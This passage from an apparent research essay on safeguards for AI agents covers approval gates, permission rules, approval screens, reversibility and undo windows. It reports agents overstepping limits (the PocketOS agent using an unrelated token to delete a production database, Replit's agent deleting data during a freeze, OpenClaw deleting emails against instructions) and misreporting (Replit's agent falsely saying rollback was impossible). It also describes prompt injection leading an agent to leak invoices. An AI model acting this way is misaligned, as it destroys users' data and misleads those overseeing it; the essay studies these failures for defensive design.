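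These rates would change the result of the earlier expected-loss example, which assumed that a gate missed 20 of 100 bad actions costing $1,000 each. A person who catches 13.6 per cent would miss about 86, for a loss of $86,400, compared with $31,600 in the reversible environment. A classifier that misses 11 to 17 per cent would leave a loss of $11,000 to $17,000. Here, a gate must catch more than about 68 per cent of bad actions to do better than the reversible environment. Auto mode caught more than that in both tests, while the testers caught far less.

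### Rules that send the decision back to the user

People might decide better in advance, before they are busy and tired. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day that included a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the person had set. The other seven, which Yan calls "overreach", went beyond those tasks. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

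One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and left the other ten for the participant to decide. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approving every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
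|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests shown to each person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when shown | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants rarely used them to decide in advance what the assistant could do. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions the assistant carried out in this group, participants had approved 133, and only 15 went ahead under an "allow" rule. Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions without interfering with any task, but only 10 of the 35 participants did so.

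The model in the middle group flagged all seven overreaching actions and referred them to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. An automatic check that refers doubtful actions to a person therefore depends heavily on how that person answers.

Approving overreach was not always a mistake, since someone might be glad that the assistant had offered $12 travel insurance they hadn't asked for. But participants had said beforehand how they would want the assistant to handle some of the same actions. In the standing-rules group, 56 requests concerned overreach that the participant had earlier said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them.

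Fewer requests did not make people more careful either, although the evidence on browser warnings cited by Wang and colleagues had suggested they might. Yan's participants with standing rules saw about 40 per cent fewer requests than those asked to approve every action, yet they approved a larger share of the overreach. The reason is unclear from Yan's data. The two groups saw somewhat different requests, because "never" and "allow" rules had already settled some of them. A session of about 11 minutes may also be too short for a lighter load to matter.

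The study had other limits. Nothing real was at stake, and Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, though the result was similar among those assigned at random. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference between the standing-rules group and the group that approved every action remained statistically significant, but the difference between the standing-rules group and the group with the AI model did not. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a firm can't judge a gate by asking its users whether they feel safe.

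Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated answers. If the firm's owner keeps approving payments to the caterer, the software might offer to allow them automatically while still asking about new payees. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle agents' requests. The practitioners' decisions depended on the risk, the task and how well they knew the agent, but also on how pressed for time they were. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. If the owner has clicked "approve" 50 times without looking, the software could base a permanent rule on payments she never checked, though Yan's version would at least ask her to confirm the rule first.

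### What the approver can see

Some requests look harmless even to a careful reader. Suppose the firm asks its agent to send an outside auditor only the totals of its supplier invoices. A hostile instruction in one of the files leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the file name are fine, and the only problem is the full invoices that the agent copied into the file several steps earlier.

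*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used requests of this kind to test four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
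| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

On the last screen, a volunteer would read that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoices and was about to send it to the auditor. The volunteer would have to compare this with the original instruction themselves.

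Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The combined statement may have helped further, but the evidence is weak because only 20 people used each screen. After adjusting for other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the statement reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It made no difference when a request's harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen.

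People did much better here than in Anthropic's experiment, even with the shortest description. The most likely reason is that half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers soon learned to expect trouble. In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, and people who were asked to approve each action stopped 60 per cent of the overreach. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. Bad requests are rare in normal work, so Anthropic's results are probably closest to what a firm should expect from routine approvals.

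The software behind the combined statement can also act as a gate. Like Cordon, it tracks where a file's contents came from. It blocks any action that would break the user's instructions or that it cannot trace. Hossain and colleagues tested it on two small AI models, with 120 hostile runs each. Harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, and each model completed four fewer harmless tasks. When the software could monitor only some of the agent's actions, the agent completed only 77 per cent of harmless tasks, because the software blocked whatever it could not trace.

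All of this assumes that the approver sees a true account of the action. If the agent writes the request itself, a hijacked agent can describe a payment to a stranger as a payment to the caterer. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that trusted software should write the request from the actual tool call, and that the approval should be valid only for that exact call. European payment rules already require something similar. The code a payer enters to confirm an online payment must be tied to the amount and payee shown, and becomes invalid if either changes.

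They tested 15 AI models as approvers. When the models read only the agent's own description, they caught less than a third of the bad requests. With a summary written by trusted software, they caught nearly all of them. The models also refused some harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text that looked suspicious. No people took part, so the experiment does not show whether a tired bookkeeper would read the better summary. Tying the approval to the exact call solves a different problem by preventing the agent from changing the payment after the bookkeeper approves it. In four of the eight agent frameworks where Kodathala and colleagues could test this, the call that ran could differ from the one the approver had seen.

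### Reviewing a staged batch

Staging moves the human check to the end, where the owner approves a list of changes instead of one request at a time. She may miss a bad payment in the list for the same reasons she would have missed it in a prompt.

A batch does spare her from interrupting other work dozens of times a day. Larger decisions also seem to get more attention. Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents before starting work, but only 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. The higher rate shows that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they catch mistakes in them, since they may reject many plans because they want the work done differently.

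A long list also leaves little time for each item. miclchen estimated that a person could review a recruiting agent's 17 changes in three to five minutes, or 11 to 18 seconds per change. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically spent 16 seconds on a short description and approved more than half of the harmful requests. Those who saw the combined effect took twice as long and still approved about a quarter. A reviewer working at the pace miclchen estimated would probably miss many of the bad changes, especially since few of the 17 would normally be bad.

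The firm could measure its own reviewer the way Anthropic measured its testers. Every few weeks, it could add a fake $48,000 invoice from the caterer to the queue, set up so that no money moves if the bookkeeper approves it, and record whether she rejects it. These fake invoices would also give her a reason to keep looking.

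## How much of what an agent does can be undone?

When a bad action gets past a reviewer, the damage depends on whether someone can still reverse it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8 per cent of agents' tool calls appeared to be irreversible. But Zhong and colleagues (2026), who built the staging file system YoloFS, collected public reports of agents misusing files and classed 40 per cent of the cases with a known outcome as unrecoverable.

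### Every action, or only the harmful ones

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its Claude models. Claude labelled each call using the instructions and conversation before it, and judged about 8,000 irreversible. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

Anthropic's staff checked the labels against internal data where they could, but privacy rules kept them from reading the sampled calls. They also could not link separate calls into sessions, so they would miss a harmful series of steps that each looked innocent. Claude had little information about whether a customer kept backups or whether a call was only a test run. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest-looking calls were security tests.

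The sample is also weighted towards long tasks made up of small steps, because each call is counted separately. An agent that fixes a program with 200 edits counts 200 times as much as one that makes a single wrong payment. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where files are easy to copy and compare. The irreversible share may be much higher for an office agent. Of the 400 daily calls in the earlier example, 30 were emails or payments. If all of those are irreversible, the share is 7.5 per cent, about nine times Anthropic's average.

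Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 reports of actual or potential harm by AI agents, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They left out cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Most of the reports, 205, came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Real harm was described in 158 reports, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm. The researchers assessed recovery only for the 207 reports of real harm or attacks. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

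| Outcome, where known | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Total loss, such as personal files with no backup | 23% |
| Partial loss, such as work not yet saved in Git | 17% |
| Recovery with substantial effort, such as from backups | 29% |
| Easy recovery, such as with one Git command | 31% |

Anthropic counted all actions and Zhong and colleagues counted only harmful ones, but this does not fully explain the gap. Mistakes are spread unevenly over an agent's actions, because many calls only read data and can rarely destroy anything. If mistakes were spread evenly, 0.8 per cent of them would be irreversible too.

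People are also far more likely to report a serious mistake than a minor one. Suppose agents make 1,000 mistakes, eight of them irreversible. If users report four of those eight and six of the other 992, 40 per cent of the reports will describe an irreversible mistake. Under-reporting on this scale is quite possible, because few people would complain publicly about a file they recovered with one command.

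The two studies also define reversibility differently. Claude judged what kind of action each call was, while Zhong and colleagues looked at how each case turned out. The same command to delete a folder is easy to reverse if the owner has a backup and impossible to reverse if she doesn't.

A firm comparing safeguards needs a third figure, the share of its own agent's mistakes that someone could undo. The earlier expected-loss example assumed 80 per cent. If the true share were 60 per cent, as in the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, and people noticed 90 per cent of the reversible mistakes in time, they would undo 54 per cent of all mistakes. The yearly loss in the reversible environment would rise from $31,600 to $48,700, and a gate that caught just over half of the bad actions would do better.

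But the figure of 60 comes from computers as their owners had set them up, many without backups. Where the type of harm was known, agents overwrote files in 44 per cent of cases, deleted them in 39 per cent, and leaked secrets in 17 per cent. A file system that stages every change could in principle reverse the overwriting and deletions, which make up 83 per cent of these cases, but not the leaks. An assumption of 80 in 100 is therefore reasonable for well-protected files, but too optimistic for an ordinary laptop.

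### When going back destroys something

Even a successful undo can do harm. In the file tests described earlier, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved copy erased a colleague's later edit every time. A merge always kept the later edit, but it removed the agent's mistake only when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. They then tried a more cautious rule, which restores the file only if nobody has changed it since the agent did. This protected the later edit in all eight trials but left the agent's mistake in place for a person to fix.

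They ran similar tests on Git and on a small database.

| What the agent did | How the researchers tried to undo it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Saved a new version in Git | Went back one version | Everything they measured returned |
| Saved the result of merging two versions | Went back one version | The files returned, but Git lost its notes on the merge |
| Saved a new version, after which a colleague saved another | Went back one version | The colleague's version dropped out of the project's current history, and the agent's stayed |
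| Created a database table, to which someone later added a row | Deleted the table | The new row disappeared with it |
| Changed a value in the database | Cancelled the transaction | Nothing, because the change had already taken effect |
| Changed a value, after the researchers had saved the old one | Put the old value back, provided nobody had changed it since | The old value returned, and later changes survived |

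While a programmer is combining two versions of a project, Git keeps a few small files that record which version is coming in. The standard undo for a saved version brought back all the project's files but not these merge notes. If the programmer then saved again, Git would record an ordinary change, with no sign that the two versions had been joined. Waghmare and Sufi's registry had listed saving a version in Git as restorable, and they concluded that this label needs a condition.

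The database table is more worrying. After the researchers deleted the table, the database matched its starting state, so a test that compared only the states before and after would have counted the undo as a success. A proper test has to check both that the mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there.

The method in the last row of the table does both. Suppose the agent has changed an invoice from $480 to $48,000. The firm can run a command that sets the amount back to $480 only if it is still $48,000. If the bookkeeper has since corrected it to $500, the command changes nothing and reports this, so someone knows to check the invoice. This method requires a record of the old value, and it repairs one entry at a time, which would be slow after a large deletion.

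Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular undo methods and ran each with only two sample texts, so the results do not show how often undo fails in practice. The later edits always came after the agent had finished, so the tests do not cover other problems that two people working at the same time could cause.

Their browser tests show that an agent's environment, in this case the design of a web page, can determine whether an action can be undone. When they closed a tab with unsaved text in a rich-text editor, neither reopening the tab nor reloading the page restored the text in Chromium, Firefox or Safari. When the page itself saved a copy after every change, the exact text came back in all three browsers after the same action.

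### PocketOS: a deletion in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its production database, the live one these companies rely on. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day, before he knew whether anyone could recover the data.

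The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, it found that some login details did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, or storage disk, at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. It needed a token, a kind of password for programs, to do this, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data.

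A single request then deleted the volume, which Crane says took nine seconds. The agent had assumed that the volume held only test data, but it held the live database. Railway kept the ordinary backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too.

Crane restored the newest copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some new customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

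Crane said that Railway's chief executive "got our data restored within 30 minutes" once the two were in touch on the Sunday (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). The restoration was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). If the rental companies had entered new bookings over the weekend, somebody would still have had to merge them with the recovered data, much as in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

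Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could cancel during that time. When a program sent the same instruction directly, Railway carried it out at once. The direct route also made the backups look unavailable on screen. But Railway kept separate "disaster backups" at another site in case of a fire or hardware failure, and these appear to have saved PocketOS.

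The deletion could be undone because the agent's token could not reach one copy of the data. It looked irreversible because the direct route to deletion, unlike the other route, had no delay. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the direct route. With that delay, Crane could have cancelled the deletion on Friday afternoon, and the drivers would have found their bookings on Saturday.

PocketOS could not have planned on the disaster backups. Before the incident, in a support thread titled *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, a Railway employee told another customer that the company kept no automatic backups of volumes after the 48 hours had passed. This is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's account. A firm deciding how much freedom to give an agent can count only on recovery methods it knows about, and preferably ones it has tried.

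The backups also did not cover every kind of deletion. A few weeks later, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same rescue in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A command inside the customer's database had deleted the tables holding its bookings and financial records. The reply on Railway's forum was that the company could not help. The volume was intact, and the database had correctly carried out an ordinary command. The customer had made no backups of its own and had to try to rebuild the data from the database's internal log. Railway's safeguards covered only the loss of the volume, though losing every table on it harms a business just as much.

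### Replit: the undo that the agent ruled out

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. The app held data on members of SaaStr, a community he founded for people in the software business. After nine days of work, SaaStr recounts, the agent deleted a database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had already declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

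The agent could do this because Replit then used one database for both testing and live data. Lemkin had assumed there were two. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after some of its queries came back empty.

When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin believed this at first, but then tried the rollback. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote on 19 July, in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's answer.

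The rollback worked because the agent never controlled the database's history. Neon, the company that ran the databases behind Replit's apps, recorded every change and typically kept the record for up to seven days. Deleting the current data added another change to that record without erasing the earlier ones, so Replit could restore the database to any moment in the retained history.

Users could have learned this from Replit's introductory guide. The Stack, which was unsympathetic to Lemkin, pointed out that the guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. But the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation. Replit later gave it access and began separating test databases from live ones, so that the agent's routine work could no longer touch customers' data.

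Replit currently keeps such a history of live databases for seven days by default, though owners can shorten this to six hours or switch it off, and some plans allow 28 days. A restore replaces all the live data with the data from the chosen second. The owner can then go further back, but she cannot return to the data she has just replaced. If a shop's agent deletes the customer list at noon and the owner restores the 11:59 version at five o'clock, she recovers the list but loses the afternoon's orders.

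Replit partly solves this by letting users open the old data in a read-only view before restoring anything. The owner could find the missing customers there and re-enter only those, which would be tedious for 1,200 records but would keep the afternoon's orders.

Both agents were wrong about what could be undone. The PocketOS agent assumed that nothing important was at stake before it deleted the volume. When Crane asked it afterwards to explain itself, it called deleting a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". Whether the deletion could be undone depended on which route the request took and on backups at another site, and neither was visible in the command. Replit's agent said there was no undo when there was one. A firm should therefore not let an agent judge whether its own actions are reversible. Anthropic's 0.8 per cent should also be treated with some caution,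 because a model supplied those labels too.

Two rescues that made the news are weak evidence of how often rescues succeed. Both worked because someone other than the agent's owner kept a copy that the agent could not delete. Many of the users in Zhong and colleagues' reports had no such copy, and some lost everything.

### What no environment can undo

Better engineering could have saved most of the lost files in those reports, but three kinds of harm would remain however well a firm builds the environment its agent runs in.

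Disclosure cannot be undone, because no system can make a stranger forget a file they have read. A firm can replace a leaked password but not a customer's medical history. In Anthropic's sample, fetching patients' records for whoever had asked was among the groups of actions that Claude rated riskiest, at 4.4 on a scale of 1 to 10. If the person asking is an impostor, the harm is permanent, and restoring the database would not help because the call changed nothing in it.

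Physical harm can't be undone either. Anthropic's list of risky actions also includes moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory, though Anthropic can't tell whether this involved a real robot or a simulation. Sodium reacts violently with water, so if an agent puts a container under a leaking pipe, moving it back to its recorded position won't repair the laboratory or heal anyone who was standing nearby.

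The third is what other people do because they relied on the agent's action. Suppose that on Monday the firm's agent orders Friday's lunch for 200 people instead of 20. The caterer buys the food, hires two extra cooks and turns down a wedding. On Thursday, the firm notices the mistake and corrects the order. Its own records are now right, but the caterer has food for 180 people who are not coming, and the wedding has gone to a competitor. The firm can compensate the caterer for some of this, but it cannot give back the chance to take the wedding instead.

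PocketOS's customers suffered this kind of harm even though the company recovered its data. The drivers who came for their cars on Saturday needed the bookings then, so restoring all the data on Sunday could not help them.

An environment can protect against all three only before the effect reaches anyone. If the mistaken lunch order had waited in a queue until the next morning, and someone had read the queue, the caterer would have lost nothing. After the order goes out, more people act on it every hour. A correction sent an hour after the order would have reached the caterer before it bought any food.

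## Are mistakes noticed while they can still be undone?

The firm noticed the mistaken lunch order three days after its agent had sent it, too late to prevent a loss to the caterer. An undo window helps only if a person or a program checks the action and responds before the window closes. The time this takes varies widely. A Citibank employee noticed the $81 trillion credit after ninety minutes, while victims of investment scams may not realise for more than a year that they have lost their money.

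### How long a window needs to be

Suppose a mistake is equally likely to come to light in any hour, however long it has already gone unnoticed. Let λ be the rate of noticing per day, so that the average time to notice is 1/λ days. A window of *w* days then catches a share

1 − exp(−λw)

of all mistakes. The table compares a firm that takes two days on average (λ = 0.5) with one that takes an hour (λ = 24).

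| Length of the window | Caught if noticing takes two days on average | Caught if noticing takes an hour on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| 1 hour | 2% | 63% |
| 1 day | 39% | Almost all |
| 3 days | 78% | Almost all |
| 7 days | 97% | Almost all |

Gmail lets users cancel an email for at most 30 seconds after sending it. That helps a sender who spots a wrong address just after pressing "send", but it is almost no help to a firm that reads its agent's mail every couple of days.

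A longer window catches more mistakes, but it also makes every correct action wait. Let *q* be the chance that an action is bad, *L* the loss if nobody stops it, and *k* the cost of delaying one action by a day. The expected cost per action is

qL × exp(−λw) + kw

The first part shrinks as the window gets longer, and the second part grows. The total is lowest when a little more waiting would cost exactly as much as it saves, which happens at

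w = (1/λ) × ln(qLλ/k)

Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad, a bad action costs $1,000, and delay costs five cents per action per day. If a mistake takes two days to notice on average, the best window for undoing actions is 2 × ln(10), or 4.6 days. It catches 90 per cent of the mistakes and cuts the expected cost per action from $1.00 to 33 cents, including the cost of delay.

Waiting initially saves money at a rate of qLλ, or 50 cents a day here. If delay cost 60 cents a day, any window would cost more than it saved, so the firm should let its agent's actions through at once.

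If the firm cut its average time to notice a mistake to an hour, the best window would shrink to about six hours and the expected cost would fall to 1.5 cents per action, not counting the cost of checking that often. A firm that already has the best window for its current checks gains nothing by lengthening it, and would do better to speed up the checks.

Several of the formula's assumptions rarely hold exactly. It assumes that people notice mistakes at a constant rate, but the firm's bookkeeper notices nothing over a weekend. Some mistakes are never noticed, which limits what any window can achieve. The formula also assumes that people undo mistakes as soon as they notice them, and that each day of waiting costs the same. But a payment due on Friday may cost nothing to delay until then and incur a late fee afterwards.

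### Delaying an effect or reversing it later

The formula describes a staged action, which does no harm while it waits, rather than a completed action that someone can still reverse. For example, the buyer of the office chair can have 120 days to dispute the charge because the shop gets its money in the meantime.

Completed actions are also easier to notice than pending ones. A caterer who receives $48,000 for a $480 invoice may well phone the firm, and PocketOS's customers found out about the deleted bookings when drivers came for their cars. Nobody outside the firm sees a payment waiting in a queue, so the firm has to assign someone to read the queue.

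On the other hand, the money may be gone before anyone notices. Suppose noticing a fraud takes two days on average, and the thief empties the receiving account after an hour on average. If both happen at constant rates, λ for noticing and μ for emptying the account, the chance that the victim is first is

λ/(λ + μ)

With λ = 0.5 and μ = 24, the chance that the victim notices in time to get the money back is 2 per cent, even if the law allows months to complain. If the receiving bank held the money for a day, the chance would rise to about 41 per cent.

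### Holding suspicious transfers

British banks normally have to deliver a transfer by the end of the next business day, and most transfers arrive much sooner. *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, from HM Treasury, has since 30 October 2024 let the payer's bank hold a suspicious transfer until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. The bank can do this only if, by the end of the first business day, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide whether to make the transfer. It must also explain the delay to the payer and cover any resulting charges and interest.

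A payment on a forged invoice could qualify. The bank could not use this power if an agent paid the right caterer a hundred times the amount owed, because nobody had deceived anyone.

The rule delays only a small share of payments. RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an opinion from the committee that checks the government's cost estimates, reports that between 0.04 and 0.24 per cent of payments would raise a potential fraud alert. Delaying only these payments helps because, under the window formula, a higher chance of fraud justifies a more expensive delay. If one flagged payment in ten is bad, instead of one in 1,000, the best window is still 4.6 days even when delay costs $5 a day, a hundred times as much as before. For most other payments, the chance of fraud is so low that any delay would cost more than it saved.

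Some delays cost far more than $5 a day. The Global Treasurer's *New Four-Day Freeze on Suspicious Payments Sparks Mortgage Concerns* (2024) describes unease in the property market, where a late payment can hold up a house purchase. An official at UK Finance, the banks' trade association, expected banks to use the power "fairly sparingly". In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), 83 per cent of UK adults said they were happy to accept slight delays for security, but they might answer differently about a four-day delay when buying a house.

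The government forecast a net benefit of £87.7 million, nearly all from banks having to reimburse fewer victims. RPC rated the plan for measuring the real effect as weak. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that the value of scams in which victims sent money by instant transfer was 21 per cent lower in the year from October 2024 than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. But the evaluation covered a different policy, a rule requiring banks to reimburse victims, which started on 7 October, 23 days before the delay power. Eight firms reported introducing holds for high-risk payments since 2023, so holds may have contributed to the fall, but their share can't be worked out from the total.

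### How long victims take to notice

Frontier Economics also has some of the best data on how long people take to report a fraud. Among reported scams from April to December 2023, victims reported 84 per cent of cases within three months. The cases reported within six months made up only 80 per cent of the total value, so larger losses tended to be reported later. Someone who buys a non-existent sofa finds out when it fails to arrive, but a fake investment can look sound for as long as the fraudster keeps sending statements. Refundee, which handles victims' claims, found that victims took 18 months or longer to report many of its investment cases, though people who hire such a company may have unusually difficult cases.

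If victims noticed at a constant rate, and 80 per cent of the lost value came to light within six months, only about 3.5 per cent would come to light within four days. Few victims would therefore realise what had happened during Britain's four-day hold, so for the hold to work, the bank has to use that time to phone them and ask.

A hold on a payment may come too late to prevent most of the loss. According to *APP Fraud report 2025* (2025), victims of romance scams make ten payments on average before they or their bank realise, and holding the tenth does not recover the first nine.

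Slow reporting also makes it hard to tell whether a safeguard works. UK losses from transfer scams rose by 19 per cent in 2025 when counted by the date banks closed the claims, but fell when counted by the date of the scam. The rise occurred partly because many of the claims closed that year concerned older scams. A firm that counts its agent's mistakes by the month someone found them could likewise blame a new safeguard for mistakes made before it was introduced.

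Some victims notice a fraud but do nothing about it. In the Payment Systems Regulator's survey, 26 per cent of recent victims had not reported the fraud to anyone. Of those who had not tried to get their money back, 46 per cent did not realise they could or thought the money was unrecoverable, and 36 per cent thought the amount was too small to bother with. PYMNTS's *53% of Scam Victims Recover Money When They Tell Their Bank* reports that 53 per cent of victims who told their bank recovered most or all of their money, compared with 12 per cent of those who did not. Part of that gap may arise because people don't report losses they already consider hopeless.

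### Cooling-off periods and recalls elsewhere

India's central bank has proposed a much shorter delay for a much larger group of payments. Moneylife's *RBI’s Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* explains that transfers above ₹10,000 (about $108) to a new recipient could wait up to an hour, during which the sender could cancel them. Payments to merchants would be exempt, according to Electronic Payments International. The proposal was open for comment until 8 May 2026.

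A one-hour window catches only 2 per cent of mistakes if people take two days on average to notice them. The proposal makes more sense if scam victims realise they have been tricked soon after the fraudster hangs up. PYMNTS found that nearly two thirds of scam victims had paid within 24 hours, which suggests that many were acting under pressure. When an agent makes a wrong payment, there is no pressure from a caller to wear off, and the hour would usually pass before anyone noticed the mistake.

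Singapore's banks impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours after a customer sets up a new digital token, the phone software used to approve payments, so a thief who has just taken over an account can't immediately use the token for high-risk changes. Since October 2025, the country's main banks have also rejected transfers, or held them for 24 hours, when they would quickly drain more than half of an account containing at least S$50,000.

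Brazil relies more on recalling money after it has arrived. In November 2021, its central bank added a return mechanism to the instant payment system Pix. A fraud victim has 80 days to complain. The recipient's bank then freezes whatever is left in the account, and the banks have seven days to decide whether the payment was fraudulent. The mechanism covers fraud and banks' technical failures but not a payer's own mistake, so it would not help with the $48,000 either.

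In the first few years of Pix's refund mechanism, victims recovered less than a tenth of the money they disputed. Eighty days is enough time to notice most frauds, but thieves usually moved the money to other accounts within minutes, and the original mechanism could freeze only the first account. A new version, which banks have had to use since February 2026, traces the money through later accounts and is meant to return it within 11 days of the complaint. Pix also lets the receiving bank block a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours before the recipient can spend it.

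In Britain, too, banks have to recover scam payments before the money moves on. Banks that had received such payments sent back 16 per cent of the value of victims' claims, according to Frontier Economics. GASA's *APP Scams and Fraud*, an opinion piece from an anti-scam organisation, argues that Britain put its delay in the wrong place. The receiving bank has to credit its customer within two hours, and the piece proposes letting it hold suspicious money for up to four business days. The receiving bank can see signs of fraud that the payer's bank cannot, such as an account opened last week that suddenly gets five large payments from strangers. Guidance from the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, now also covers delays to incoming payments.

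### Bangladesh Bank's lost weekend

In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 payment orders, worth about $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh keeps dollars. They sent the orders on a Thursday evening, just before Bangladesh's Friday and Saturday weekend, and had disabled the printer that produced a paper record of each order.

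| Date | Dhaka | New York | Manila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 February | The thieves send the orders after office hours | The Fed pays five orders and holds 30 | Closed for the night |
| Friday 5 February | Weekend, but staff find the printer broken | Open | $81 million arrives, and withdrawals begin |
| Saturday 6 February | Staff restart the printer, find the Fed's queries and try to reach New York | Closed | Closed |
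| Sunday 7 February | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Monday 8 February | The bank asks Manila to stop the payments | Open | Closed for Lunar New Year |
| Tuesday 9 February | Open | Open | About $58 million leaves the accounts |

Bangladesh Bank's staff found the fraud about a day and a half after the orders went out. With a constant rate and a three-day window, that would have been soon enough. But they needed someone in New York or Manila to act, and the three cities' next shared working day was Tuesday. By the time the Manila branch handled the stop requests, the thieves were emptying the accounts. Much of the money went through casinos, and the Philippines returned only about $15 million that year.

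The Fed stopped the other 30 orders, worth about $850 million, before paying them. This was partly luck, because the Manila branch was on Jupiter Street and "Jupiter" appeared in the name of a company under US sanctions. The Fed's fifth payment, $20 million for a Sri Lankan foundation, got as far as another bank on the route, where staff queried the spelling "fandation", and the money went back. Checks before the money reached its destination saved about $870 million, nearly sixty times as much as the recall recovered that year.

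Britain's rule avoids part of this problem because it counts business days. A bank that receives an order on a Thursday can hold it until the end of the following Wednesday, whereas a limit of 96 hours would run out on Monday. But counting one country's business days doesn't help when the person who has to act is in another country.

### The agent that would not stop

Summer Yue directs research at Meta on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want. In early 2026, she tried out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her email. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. When she connected her main inbox in February, the agent deleted more than 200 emails. She could not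 stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent lost her instruction when the software shortened the conversation. This can also happen in Claude Code. Zhong and colleagues found the same cause in 28 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. They point out that a better model alone can't fix this, because the instruction is no longer there to follow.

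Yue noticed the deletions as they happened, so a faster alert wouldn't have helped much. The emails disappeared between her first attempt to stop the agent and the moment she reached the computer. If an agent deletes one email a second, and its owner takes 20 seconds to notice and another three minutes to stop it, it will delete 200 emails. An instant alert would save only 20 of them.

Intelligibberish (2026) reports that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, suggested typing "/stop". A fixed command can work where plain English fails if the program that runs the agent carries it out without going through the model. But the owner has to know the command beforehand, and it has to work from wherever she is. Yan takes the incident as a sign that human intervention may come too late once an agent has started.

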